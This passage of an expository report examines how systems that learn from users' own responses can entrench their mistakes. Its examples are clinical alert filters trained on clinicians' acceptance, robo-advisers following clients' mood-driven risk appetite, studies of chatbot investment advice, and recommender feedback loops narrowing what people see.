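| Vaccine orders | 331.3 | 326.3 |

Clinicians saw 42% fewer reminders, a gain for those who have to click through them, and ordered about as many vaccines. The difference in orders was well within what chance could produce (P = .38).

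### What the steady vaccine orders leave open

The pilot could have missed a sizeable loss because it had only three weeks of data on each side of the comparison, and weekly orders varied a good deal while the system was on (standard deviation 23.6). The published averages and standard deviations are compatible with a true fall of 40 orders a week, or 12%, but also with the 1% loss the team expected and with no loss at all.

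A longer pilot would narrow this range but would not solve a more basic problem. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how clinicians would have responded to an alert they never saw. The system hides reminders mainly from clinicians who rarely respond to them. If a doctor ignored every reminder before the pilot, the reminders weren't leading to any vaccinations, so hiding them doesn't change the weekly total of orders. Steady orders confirm that the model can recognise such doctors, but they don't show that those doctors' patients didn't need the vaccine.

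The total also doesn't show who received the vaccine. Orders could stay at 330 a week while falling in one group of patients and rising in another. Chen and colleagues found that the profile of clinicians who accepted alerts did not change during the pilot, and they infer that the profile of patients offered the vaccine did not change either. They planned to confirm this in later studies. Even if they are right, any groups of patients who were missing out before the pilot would still have been missing out during it.

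Clinicians in the pilot showed little sign of paying more attention to the reminders that remained. They responded to a larger share of alerts, but only because there were fewer alerts. Responses fell slightly, from 1,162 to 1,118 a week, and the response rate drifted down over the six weeks. Relief from alert fatigue might take longer than six weeks, or require cutting more than one of the hospital's 107 alerts.

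The filter may also have trouble detecting a change in a doctor's behavior. If a doctor who never used to offer the vaccine becomes keen on it after a lecture, the system still hides most of the reminders. The doctor then has few chances to respond, so the recorded history stays poor. The visits exempt from suppression help because they keep producing new responses. Any vaccine the doctor orders without a reminder would also help.

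A shingles vaccine was a sensible place to start because a mistake does little harm. A patient who misses the reminder at one visit can usually have the vaccine at the next. The same method is riskier for a warning about a drug that could stop the patient's heart.

### Acceptance is a poor stand-in for benefit

A warning's expected benefit is how often the clinician acts on it multiplied by how much harm each such action prevents, minus the burden of the interruption. A filter trained on acceptance estimates how often the clinician will act but not how much harm that would prevent.

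Suppose a hospital shows two warnings 1,000 times each. One is a reminder to repeat a routine blood test. Doctors act on it 400 times, and each time has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a serious injury, so the reminder prevents 0.4 injuries on average. The other warns of a dangerous drug interaction. Doctors act on it only 40 times, because most of the patients have a good reason to take both drugs, but each time has a 1 in 20 chance of preventing a serious injury, so this warning prevents 2 injuries on average. A filter that ranks warnings by how often doctors act on them would hide the drug warning first, even though it prevents five times as many injuries.

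Suppose two doctors, Cole and Diaz, each prescribe the same dangerous combination to the same patient. Cole has acted on this warning 20% of the time, and Diaz 1%. If the filter hides warnings with less than a 5% chance of acceptance, Cole sees the warning and Diaz doesn't, though the patient is in equal danger either way. A check's objections shouldn't depend on the decision-maker's attitude, but here the warning disappears because Diaz has usually ignored it.

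Hiding the warning from Diaz does patients little harm if she would continue to act on it only 1% of the time. If one in 20 actions prevents an injury, showing her 1,000 warnings prevents only 0.5 injuries, while showing them to Cole, who acts on 20%, prevents 10. But Diaz may be ignoring the warning because it arrives among dozens of pointless ones. If the hospital hid only the pointless ones and her response rate rose to 20%, the same 1,000 warnings would prevent 10 injuries. A filter trained on her past behaviour hides this warning as well as the pointless ones.

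Diaz may be right to ignore the warning, but her record of dismissals can't show whether she is. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined how often frequent overriders are wrong. It looked at drug interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where many unimportant warnings had already been screened out. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Of the 496 overrides, 338 were appropriate and 158, about a third, were not. The inappropriate ones put patients at risk of heart damage, sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. A filter trained on which alerts clinicians accept would hide the most alerts from these same clinicians.

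Such a filter might also show junior doctors fewer alerts than senior ones. In an academic emergency department, residents overrode 64% of medication alerts and faculty physicians 56%, according to *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the doctors' specialty, the severity of patients' conditions and other factors. The study did not establish whether the residents' extra overrides were mistakes. If they were, the filter could hide warnings that these less experienced doctors should have followed.

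The Seoul data also show that a computer log may not record acceptance correctly. The log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted and 200 as overridden. The accepted alerts were hardly more likely to be appropriate (7.7%) than the overridden ones (7.0%), so a filter trained on this log would have learned almost nothing about which ones were. But the reviewers found that many physicians had withdrawn an order after an alert and then prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. When the reviewers counted these cases as overrides, only 27 accepted alerts remained. Of these, 13 were appropriate (48%), compared with 15 of the 355 overridden alerts (4%).

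Physicians' final decisions were therefore a fairly good guide to which alerts had merit, and better data would improve the filter. But the filter would still treat the 15 mistaken overrides as evidence that similar alerts are not worth showing. Masud and colleagues also warn that machine-learning filters in general may perpetuate poor clinical decisions by relying on users' responses.

### Predicting the doctor or examining the prescription

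Some models in medication alert research predict how a doctor will respond to an alert, while others check the prescription itself for errors. Graafsma and colleagues' review includes examples of both.

A 2022 model by Liu and colleagues predicts whether clinicians will respond to a medication alert. It used 3.5 million alerts shown to 8,270 clinicians at an American university medical centre in 2019. When set to keep at least 99% of the alerts that clinicians would respond to, the best version could filter out 54% of all alerts. Clinicians responded to 19% of the alerts that remained.

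These figures imply that the hospital's users responded to roughly 300,000 alerts in the year, and that the filter would have hidden about 3,000 of them. That may be a good trade for almost 1.9 million fewer interruptions, depending on what the 3,000 were about and how many of the other hidden alerts were correct warnings that users had wrongly ignored. The 99% target doesn't protect those warnings, because hiding an alert that users ignored counts as a success.

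Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, went further towards personalisation by including each physician's identity in their model's data. They trained it on 6,453 prescriptions at a teaching hospital in Taiwan, and their best version predicted physicians' responses to alerts with 88% accuracy. They proposed that the software interrupt a physician only if it predicted that the physician would accept the alert. Otherwise it would show a less intrusive message or nothing, and a weekly email would list all the alerts. The email is a useful safeguard because it lets physicians see the warnings that weren't shown, but it would come too late for a drug that a patient takes the same evening.

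MedAware, a commercial system, checks prescriptions using anomaly detection. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes this method as using historical data to model what is likely in a given context, then flagging anything very improbable. If patients like this one almost never receive a certain drug or dose, the software raises an alert. It doesn't need data on whether the prescriber tends to heed alerts, so Cole and Diaz would get the same warning.

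Sheba Medical Center in Israel ran MedAware silently for several months and then switched it on in an internal medicine department. Graafsma and colleagues report its results alongside those of the hospital's older, rule-based system. The older system produced alerts on 37.1% of prescriptions, and 16% of the alerts were clinically relevant. MedAware's alerts amounted to 0.4% of prescriptions, and 85% were clinically relevant. Doctors changed their orders after 43% of MedAware's alerts and 5.3% of the older system's.

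Bonesteel, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, summarise this as nearly 100 times fewer alerts and over eight times as many prescribing changes. The eightfold increase is in changes per alert, and the totals look very different. One author works at Sheba.

| Per 1,000 prescriptions | Rule-based system | MedAware |
|---|---|---|
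| Alerts | 371 | 4 |
| Clinically relevant alerts | 59 | 3.4 |
| Alerts that led to a change | 20 | 1.7 |

If the percentages are representative, the older system gave doctors about 17 times as many relevant warnings as MedAware, mixed with more than 300 irrelevant ones. A hospital that replaced it with MedAware would lose most of those relevant warnings. However, MedAware runs on top of the existing system. AHRQ's *Using a machine learning system to identify and prevent medication prescribing errors* summarises a retrospective study in which 68.2% of MedAware's alerts were ones the existing software would not have produced. Reviewers judged 79.7% of MedAware's alerts clinically valid.

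Anomaly detection learns what is normal from past prescriptions. It can therefore catch a doctor's departures from common practice, even habitual ones, but not a mistake that most doctors make.

Hospitals can also predict doctors' behaviour without using the predictions to decide which alerts each doctor sees. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) turned such predictions into readable suggestions for changing the alert rules. VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) gives the example that users are less likely to accept a breast cancer screening alert if the patient is in a hospice. An expert can see that this is a good reason to drop the alert for hospice patients, whoever their doctor is.

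Of 1,727 suggestions, 76 matched changes that staff later made by hand, and another 20 matched best practice according to interviews with clinicians. Together these 96 would have removed 9.3% of nearly 3 million alerts. That is far less than the 54% in Liu and colleagues' study, and the requirement for a clinical justification may partly explain the difference. The other 94% of the suggestions had neither form of support. Some of them may have been sound, but the low share with support is a reason to have people review such rules before the software applies them.

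Masud and colleagues propose using the patient's history instead of the doctor's. If a patient has taken a drug safely since the allergy was recorded, the allergy alert is probably false. In their data, 52% of alerts were for patients who had received the drug since then. The researchers did not confirm that all of these patients had tolerated it, and some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction in patients who tolerated them before. But because the method relies on evidence about the patient's risk, a doctor who ignores every alert would still get the ones that matter.

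### The missing measurements of harm

None of these studies measured how a filter that learns from individual clinicians affects the number of injuries. Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies of AI for improving hospital medication alerts, but a hospital put the AI into use in only two of them. Both of those systems check for prescription errors. The two models that predict doctors' responses, by Liu and colleagues and by Poly and colleagues, had been tested only on past data.

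Little had changed by 2026. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026) report in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* that filters which learn individual prescribers' responses have proved feasible at single sites. No randomised trial across several sites has tested whether they reduce injuries from medication. The studies in that review date from March 2024 or earlier, but a 2025 paper on alerts for HIV prevention, *Association of an HIV-Prediction Model with Uptake of Preexposure Prophylaxis*, still describes adapting alerts to a clinician's predicted response as a future possibility. In that study, alerts became almost eight times as frequent and more patients received preventive medicine. Clinicians may well have accepted a smaller share of the alerts even though more patients benefited.

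Newer evaluations still tend to report how often clinicians accept alerts. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) covers MedGuard, a machine-learning system that checks whether prescriptions fit the patient's diagnoses. MedGuard produced alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. Every accepted alert led to a change, but some changes added a missing diagnosis to the record, and only those that corrected an inappropriate prescription directly alter what the patient takes.

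The closest thing to a measurement of missed warnings comes from a study of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied a widely used model that rescores every patient every 15 minutes. It produced about 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals often let staff mute such alerts temporarily, so the researchers simulated muting them for eight hours after each alert.

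Muting lowered the model's score for telling which patients were about to develop sepsis from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers think this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often set off false alarms early on, and muting those also hides the alerts that come shortly before the illness begins. The muting rule used a timer and did not adapt to individual doctors. Clinicians did not see the model's alerts during the study, so no patient missed treatment because of the muting. A filter that learned from early dismissals could fail in the same way, by hiding alerts about a patient just before they become correct.

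A hidden alert does not always lead to an injury. Nurses catch some errors after a doctor has overridden a warning, although Alruwaili and colleagues note that nurses catch fewer on night shifts and when the workload is high. Légat and colleagues found only one study of patient outcomes after overridden allergy alerts, and injuries were infrequent. But Masud and colleagues cite research in which inappropriate overrides were associated with a sixfold increase in the risk of injury from a drug. The average override may be harmless while a small group of overrides causes most of the injuries, so a filter's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how it handles that group.

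Hospitals could study the effects of a filter directly by having it show a small random sample of the alerts it would normally hide, which would reveal how doctors respond to them now. Reviewers could also check the records of patients whose alerts were hidden, as the reviewers in Seoul did for alerts that physicians saw. They would need many records to detect rare injuries. If one hidden alert in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, a review of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of finding none.

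## Records from financial advice: following a client's risk appetite or questioning it

Financial advisers, unlike prescribing software, are supposed to adapt to their clients. But what clients say about risk also reflects their mood and their beliefs about the market, so an adviser who simply follows it may build the client's mistakes into the portfolio.

### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

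Most automated investment advisers, or robo-advisers, turn a client's questionnaire answers into a risk score. According to *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019), Wealthfront, an early American robo-adviser, asked clients how they would react to losses and whether they cared more about maximising gains or minimising losses, or about both equally.

Questionnaires measure risk appetite only roughly. In one experiment that Alsabah and colleagues cite, the same investors filled in six standard questionnaires, and their scores correlated only weakly with each other. People also tend to accept more risk in hypothetical questions than with real money.

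To turn a score into a portfolio, most robo-advisers use some form of mean-variance analysis, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. In the simplest case, the client divides their savings between a broad fund of stocks and a safe asset, and the rule is:

share in stocks = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

The expected excess return is how much more stocks are expected to earn than the safe asset. Variance is the square of volatility, the typical size of the ups and downs in stock returns. Risk aversion is higher for people with less appetite for risk. The rule comes from choosing the share w that maximises w × excess return − ½ × risk aversion × w² × variance. Each additional dollar in stocks adds the same expected return but more risk than the dollar before it, so the best share is where the added return just offsets the added risk.

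Suppose stocks have an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, so the variance is 0.04. Erin has a risk aversion of 4, and the rule puts 0.05 / (4 × 0.04), or 31.25%, of her savings in stocks. Frank has a risk aversion of 2 and gets 62.5%. If each has $100,000 and the stock market falls by 40%, Erin loses $12,500 and Frank loses $25,000.

Suppose Erin fills in the questionnaire again after several good years for stocks, and her answers now resemble Frank's. The system lowers its estimate of her risk aversion to 2 and doubles her share in stocks, although the market is no safer than before. When the market falls by 40%, she has $75,000 left instead of the $87,500 she would have had with her earlier share. Badly shaken, she goes back to answering like someone with a risk aversion of 4, and the system cuts her share in stocks to 31%. The market then returns to its old level, and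 she ends up with about $90,600.

If the system had kept her at 31% stocks throughout, buying more after the fall to restore that share, she would have about $105,700. A constant 62.5% would have given her about $106,300. These sums exclude interest on the safe asset. Following her mood costs her about $15,000 because she holds the most stocks before the fall and the fewest before the recovery. Cutting her stocks would have protected her if the market had kept falling, but a system that follows her mood cannot predict whether the market will fall further or recover.

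The rule also shows how a mistaken belief can look like an appetite for risk, as with Ben and his launch. If Erin's risk aversion is still 4 but she now believes that stocks will beat the safe asset by 10% a year, she will want 62.5% in stocks, just as Frank does.

### How much loss a client can bear, and what the rules require

Risk capacity sets a separate limit. Suppose Frank needs $80,000 of his $100,000 in savings for a house next year. He can afford to lose 20%, so to withstand a 40% fall in the market, he can put no more than half of his savings in stocks. His risk appetite supports 62.5%, but the lower limit should apply.

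A client's capacity for risk depends on facts such as income, debts, other savings and the time until the client needs the money. They can also change with the market, since a boom makes investors richer, but they are easier to verify than a feeling about risk. Some firms have relied mainly on these facts. Alsabah and colleagues report that Betterment, another large robo-adviser, considered a client's age, income, goals and time horizon in choosing a portfolio, but not their subjective risk tolerance.

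Under the European Union directive MiFID II, a firm that gives investment advice must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives. Its recommendations must suit the client's ability to bear losses as well as their risk tolerance. The firm must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the client's information is reliable, including by looking for obvious inaccuracies.

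In the United States, robo-advisers are fiduciaries under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, so they must act in the client's best interest. Brokers have followed a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, since 2020. They need a reasonable basis to believe a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given a profile that includes risk tolerance, financial situation, time horizon and need for ready cash.

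A high risk tolerance on a questionnaire is therefore not enough to justify a risky portfolio in either place. But firms have considerable discretion over what to do when a client's risk tolerance rises with the market. Singapore's financial regulator was more specific in 2017, proposing that robo-advisers should be able to resolve inconsistent answers by asking further questions or contacting the client.

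### How well human advisers question their clients

Human advisers could in principle talk Erin out of her change of heart. *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) tested whether advisers do this in practice. Trained actors visited financial advisers in the United States, posing as clients with different portfolios. Some chased returns by buying whatever had recently gone up, which suits advisers who earn money from trades. Others held a lot of their own employer's stock, or a well-diversified set of index funds with very low fees.

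The advisers generally failed to correct their clients' biases, and often reinforced those that were profitable for the advisers. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees. Even when a client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio, the advisers objected to it and pushed those funds.

Advisers also strongly influence how much risk their clients take. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, studied more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients. The least risk-tolerant clients had about 40% of their portfolios in risky assets, and the most tolerant had 80%. But risk tolerance, age, income, financial knowledge and other recorded traits together explained only 12% of the variation in the share of risky assets. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 30%.

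One explanation is that cautious clients look for cautious advisers. To test it, Foerster and colleagues followed clients who had to switch because their adviser had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from those typical of the old adviser's clients and towards those of the new adviser's, so advisers caused at least some of the difference. The 12% figure may still understate how much clients' preferences matter, because a firm's record of risk tolerance is a rough measure.

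Advisers' personal investments strongly predicted what their clients owned. Such an adviser is independent of the client in the wrong way, because the portfolio of a client such as Erin should reflect her risk appetite, not the adviser's.

Advice can also get cautious people to invest more. In an earlier version of the study, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) used a change in Canadian licensing rules that reduced the number of advisers everywhere except Quebec. They estimated that having an adviser raised a household's share of risky assets by 30 percentage points. If such assets earn 6 percentage points a year more than safe ones, this increase adds 1.8 percentage points to the household's annual return. But the clients' annual fees were about 1.7 percentage points higher than those of a simple fund that adjusts its risk to the investor's age, which offset nearly all of the gain.

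Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that many advisers believe in what they sell, so commissions alone may not explain bad advice. They used the personal trading records of almost 500,000 clients and of most of the more than 4,000 advisers in their sample. The advisers traded often, chased returns, diversified too little and bought expensive funds, just as their clients did. Annual fund expenses averaged 2.44% in the advisers' own portfolios and 2.35% in their clients'. After costs, both groups earned about 3% a year less than passive benchmarks. The advisers kept investing this way after they left the industry, so they were not doing it to impress clients.

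These errors are correlated between adviser and client, which makes a second opinion nearly worthless. An adviser who expects last year's best fund to do best again won't object when a client expects the same, however honest the adviser is. Rules against conflicts of interest would not help, because the error doesn't come from a conflict.

None of these three studies isolates what happens when the client states an opinion. *Client Involvement in Expert Advice* (Hackethal, Laudenbach and colleagues, 2018) comes closest. German law had required banks to keep written minutes of advice sessions since 2010, and the researchers read the minutes of about 17,000 sessions at a large bank. Advisers normally recommended expensive but well-diversified funds from a preselected list. The researchers looked for sessions where the client brought their own idea, such as a Jamaican bond that one client had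 picked out beforehand.

Only 8% of clients ever proposed their own investment ideas, and those ideas accounted for about 2% of recommended purchases. Advisers tended to go along with them. These clients ended up with less diversified portfolios that fluctuated more, without earning significantly more, even after accounting for their risk preferences. They were just as satisfied with the bank as other clients, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown that the advice had got worse.

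This evidence calls for some caution. Clients who bring ideas differ from other clients in ways that the bank's data may miss. Advisers also wrote the minutes themselves and had an incentive to record a risky purchase as the client's idea. But a study by Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, which Hackethal and colleagues cite, found similar behavior among life insurance agents in India. The agents went along with customers' mistaken beliefs about which product suited them, even when the more suitable product would have paid a higher commission.

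Human advisers are therefore an imperfect standard for judging a robo-adviser's independence. Their advice often reflects the client's mistaken beliefs while giving too little weight to the client's risk appetite. A robo-adviser could do better on both and still be far from an adequate check on the client's judgment.

### How automated advisers could learn a client's risk appetite

Alsabah and colleagues propose replacing the questionnaire with real choices. Their robo-adviser occasionally asks the client to pick a portfolio, then uses the rule for the share in stocks to work out the risk aversion that would make this choice the best one. With the figures used earlier, a client who picks 62.5% in stocks would have a risk aversion of 2. The system averages these estimates and invests on the client's behalf once it has asked often enough. It cannot ask constantly because choosing takes the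 client's time. Alsabah and colleagues assume this takes an hour a month, valued at $29.51, or about 0.08% of an average account of $37,500.

Averaging a client's choices reduces the effect of random mistakes. In the simulations, a client's true risk aversion lies between 2.2 and 8.3, and any single choice can be off by as much as 3 in either direction. For a client in the middle of the range, the typical error is about 1.8 for one choice and 0.5 for the average of twelve. The simulated robo-adviser did better than clients who chose for themselves every month, even if choosing cost them nothing. It did better because it was consistent, which is also why Goldberg's models of psychologists outperformed the psychologists themselves.

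Mistakes that always go in the same direction are harder to remove, because the basic model assumes that clients are right on average. Alsabah and colleagues say the model extends easily to clients who consistently misjudge their own risk preference, but the system would need other evidence of how large that error is. The model also assumes that clients judge the market's prospects correctly, so it would wrongly treat Erin's optimism about the market as risk appetite.

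Alsabah and colleagues let a client's risk aversion vary with the state of the market, because investors become bolder when the market is doing well. Their robo-adviser learns a separate value for each state and treats it as the client's true preference in that state. Averaging removes the effect of a bad day from the estimate, but not the effect of a mood that comes with every boom. The robo-adviser would therefore learn that Erin likes to hold more stocks in good times, and would buy them for her.

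Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, distinguish a client's actual risk aversion from what the client reports. In their model, the client feels exuberant after good recent returns and understates her risk aversion, and she overstates it after bad ones.

Capponi and colleagues' remedy is to ask clients about their risk appetite less often. If a client reacts to the average monthly return since the last contact, yearly contact reduces the typical distortion to 29% of what it would be with monthly contact (1/√12), because good and bad months partly cancel out. The drawback is that the system may go months without information about a new job or a divorce that has changed how much risk the client wants. Capponi and colleagues prove that one frequency gives the best balance. It is lower for clients whose mood follows the market closely, and higher for clients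 whose circumstances change quickly. Wealthfront similarly allowed one change of risk score a month, and encouraged clients who attempted more than three in a year to find another investment manager.

A robo-adviser that asks about risk appetite less often must still decide what to do when a client's true risk aversion rises in a recession, as it tends to. The reward for holding stocks is typically higher at such times, so a client who sells gets a lower return per unit of risk over the long run. Capponi and colleagues consider how far a robo-adviser should go against the client's wishes to prevent this. They find that cutting the share in stocks during a recession lowers the return per unit of risk by more than an equal increase in the share raises it. As a compromise, they suggest keeping the share constant through good times and bad.

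That would have served Erin well, but if her risk aversion has really changed and isn't just a mood, the constant share overrides her preference for the sake of a performance measure she may not care about. She may also have good reason to be careful, for example if she could lose her job in the recession. Capponi and colleagues add that going against a client will be harder for software than for a human adviser, because a client who distrusts algorithms will be less forgiving if the market then falls.

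Both proposals are mathematical models with simulated clients. A 2018 industry survey of more than 200 robo-advisers, which Capponi and colleagues cite, found that they mostly relied on online questionnaires.

### What robo-advisers have done for real investors

The field evidence on robo-advisers is fairly encouraging. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied a service that calculated a recommended portfolio for each investor, who could accept or override it. According to Alsabah and colleagues, investors who adopted the service diversified more and became less prone to three common biases: trend chasing, the disposition effect (selling investments that have gained and holding on to those that have lost), and the rank effect (trading the best and worst performers in a portfolio and neglecting the rest).

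So software can adapt to investors and still reduce their mistakes. It probably helped that this service calculated what each investor should hold instead of predicting what they would like to buy.

Brière, Huynh and Niall, of the asset manager Amundi, describe a robo-adviser in an employee savings plan that also left the final decision to the investor. Investors answered questions about their risk aversion, experience and time horizon, then saw the proposed portfolio next to their current one. If their portfolio later drifted from the target, they received an email alert. Those who signed up invested 3% more in stocks, from an average of 22%, and their risk-adjusted returns improved by about 2% a year after fees between 2016 and 2021. An alert made them 29% more likely to rebalance, against a baseline rate of 10%. Automatic rebalancing would have raised their returns only slightly.

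Amundi has a commercial interest in such services, and people who sign up for a robo-adviser may already be paying more attention to their savings. Still, the alerts have a feature that SmartCDS lacked. The state of the portfolio triggers them, so an investor who ignores one email can expect another when the portfolio drifts again.

Brière and colleagues are more worried about recommender systems that base their suggestions on investors' past behaviour or on what similar investors hold. They warn that these systems may reinforce biases and reduce diversification. If Erin bought technology stocks at the top of a boom, such a system would suggest more of them, or whatever other people who bought at the top are holding.

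### What chatbots recommend to bold and cautious investors

Many investors now ask a chatbot instead of a financial adviser. Brière and colleagues cite a survey in which 62% of investors in Britain, Germany, France and Italy said they use AI tools to help with investment decisions.

In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini how an imaginary investor should invest $10,000. The investor was 15, 30 or 50 years old and willing to take few, some or a lot of risks. The researchers ran each of the 27 combinations of chatbot, age and risk appetite ten times, for 270 baseline prompts. They then compared the recommended portfolios with a cheap index fund that holds stocks from around the world.

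| Risk | Measure | Chatbots | Index fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much in one country | Share of stocks that are American | Over 93% | 59% |
| Too much in one sector | Concentration in particular industries | Higher, with 5% more in technology and 8% more in consumer cyclicals, such as cars | – |
| Trend chasing | Share in the three most traded stocks of the past three months | Up to 28% | 9% |
| Active investment | Share in single stocks and actively managed funds | Over 51% | None |
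| Costs | Annual fund expenses | Higher | 0.07% |

The chatbots adapted to the investor's risk appetite, but not as the portfolio rule recommends. Under that rule, a bold client holds more of the same broad fund than a cautious one does. The chatbots instead gave bold investors more individual stocks and active funds, and higher fees. In the most extreme comparison, trend chasing rose from under 1% of the portfolio for cautious investors to 38% for bold ones. A bold client is risking larger losses in exchange for a higher expected return, and higher fees and last quarter's most popular stocks are a poor way to provide that return.

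About 95% of the answers included a disclaimer, usually advice to do one's own research or consult a professional. Because almost every portfolio came with a disclaimer, whether it was good or bad, investors can't use the disclaimer to judge a particular portfolio.

The researchers then tried adding instructions to the prompt, using only ChatGPT. Stating that the investor refused to pay management fees did not significantly reduce costs, and active investments still made up over 48% of the portfolio. A broader instruction to avoid common mistakes, such as poor diversification and active management, worked much better. Trend chasing fell to about the level of the index fund, and the share of American investments fell to 80%, though costs and concentration remained above the benchmark. The broader instruction helped bold investors more than cautious ones. To write it, investors have to know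 which mistakes they are likely to make, which is one argument for AI advisers built to challenge investors without being asked.

A third instruction gave ChatGPT an investor's personal goal, to invest in a socially responsible way. ChatGPT moved money into utilities and raised the share of active investments by 29%, and costs went up. Although the advice looked more personal, the portfolios' average rating for environmental and social performance did not improve significantly, and their risk-adjusted returns were significantly worse than the index fund's.

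Over the 18 months from July 2023, the baseline portfolios from ChatGPT and Gemini did about as well as the index fund for the risk they took, while Copilot's did significantly worse. Winder and colleagues credit a boom in technology stocks with keeping the results from being worse, since it would have raised the returns of any portfolio that held many of them.

The baseline version of ChatGPT was GPT-3.5, and the newest models in a follow-up test were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. They showed the same five risks, with even more concentration by sector and higher costs. Models have changed so much since then that the percentages are a poor guide to what a chatbot would recommend today.

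The biases also have little to do with learning about the user, since each prompt gave an age and an attitude to risk, and the chatbot had no history to draw on. Winder and colleagues trace the biases mainly to the training data, in which American companies and stock tips are heavily represented. An investor who reads the same financial news may have picked up the same biases, so the chatbot could fail to question them even though it knows almost nothing about the investor. Finding out whether it becomes more agreeable once it knows the investor's views would take sycophancy tests on financial agents.

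Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, found that chatbots can also be too cautious. They described ten fictional clients to 190 experienced advisers, mostly at private banks in Western Europe, and asked them to recommend one of seven portfolios, from the safest (1) to the riskiest (7). ChatGPT and Gemini received the same cases. The human advisers' average choice was 3.68, and the chatbots' averages were between 0.19 and 1.15 steps lower. They estimate that each step down lowers the client's expected return by about one percentage point a year but barely reduces long-term volatility.

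This does not contradict Winder and colleagues, since a chatbot could recommend too few stocks and also pick them badly. Winder and colleagues examined which stocks and funds the chatbots picked and what those investments cost, while Baeckström and Matkovskyy compared how much overall risk chatbots and human advisers chose from a fixed menu.

In their experiment, some prompts also included a human adviser's personal details and investments, which should make no difference to what a client needs. When given these details, Gemini tended to recommend the riskiest portfolios more often if the adviser's own investments were risky, as the human advisers did. The effect nearly disappeared without the details, and ChatGPT showed almost no such effect with or without them. An adviser who drafts recommendations with software that stores the adviser's own profile could therefore let their own taste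 for risk influence the advice, while believing that the software had assessed the client.

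## Records from recommender systems: whether learning from choices narrows what people see

Recommender systems choose which videos, films, products or posts to show each person. They have been learning from users' choices for two decades, on platforms with billions of users, so if this learning narrows what people see, the effect should be visible there. Simulations often produce narrowing, but studies of real platforms have mostly found small effects, some of them toward greater variety.

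### How the loop works

A recommender predicts which items a user will choose, shows the most promising ones, records what the user does and retrains on those records. But the records depend on what the system showed, so an item that never appears on the screen gets few clicks, even if the user would have liked it.

Suppose Grace watches, on average, 55% of the cooking videos that an app offers her and 45% of the travel videos. In the first week, the app offers 50 of each, so cooking makes up 55% of her viewing, and the app raises cooking's share of the next week's offers to 55%. With 55 cooking videos and 45 travel videos on offer, cooking makes up 60% of her viewing, and the app raises cooking's share to 60%. The ratio of cooking to travel offers grows by a factor of 55/45, or 1.22, every week. Cooking's share of the offers reaches 73% in week 6, 88% in week 11 and 98% in week 21.

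Grace's tastes never change in this example. The offers narrow because the app counts her views without adjusting for how often it offered each kind of video. If it divided views by offers, its estimates would be correct every week: 55% for cooking and 45% for travel. But even with correct estimates, an app designed to get as many views as possible would offer her only cooking videos, because she is more likely to watch them.

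### What the simulations assume and find

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Each user picked one item per round. Users knew roughly 98% of an item's value before choosing, but they favoured items near the top of the list. An item in tenth place had 16% of the weight it would have had in first place.

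The simulation measures the overlap between two users' choices as the number of items both have chosen divided by the number at least one has chosen. The benchmark is an ideal recommender that ranks items by their true value to each user. When a system was trained only once, the overlap between similar users' choices was slightly above the benchmark for a while and then returned to it. When the system was retrained every round, the overlap stayed above the benchmark for every method except random recommendation, with no matching gain in usefulness. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had converged the most. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to account for the recommender's influence reduced the overlap and made the recommendations more useful.

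Tastes can also change in response to what people see. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model a user whose interest in an item rises with each click and falls each time the user passes it over. They call the process degenerate if interest eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it started. In the simplest version of their model, each showing changes interest according to this rule:

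new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + b

If b is 0 and k is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 117 after 50 showings. If k is −0.1, as it might be for someone who tires of seeing the same thing, interest falls to almost 0. Whether interest keeps growing therefore depends on the person, and the recommender can only speed up or slow down the change.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated how a user with runaway interests responded to five recommenders, each showing five items at a time from a pool of 100. The user's strongest interests and the items shown both soon narrowed to about five under every recommender except the random one. Systems with perfect information about the user narrowed them faster than systems that had to learn by trial and error, so better prediction does not protect against narrowing. The best remedies were to keep trying items at random and to keep adding new ones at a steady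 rate. Adding new items faster slowed the drift in interests under every system, but did not stop it when a system with perfect information always picked the user's current favourites.

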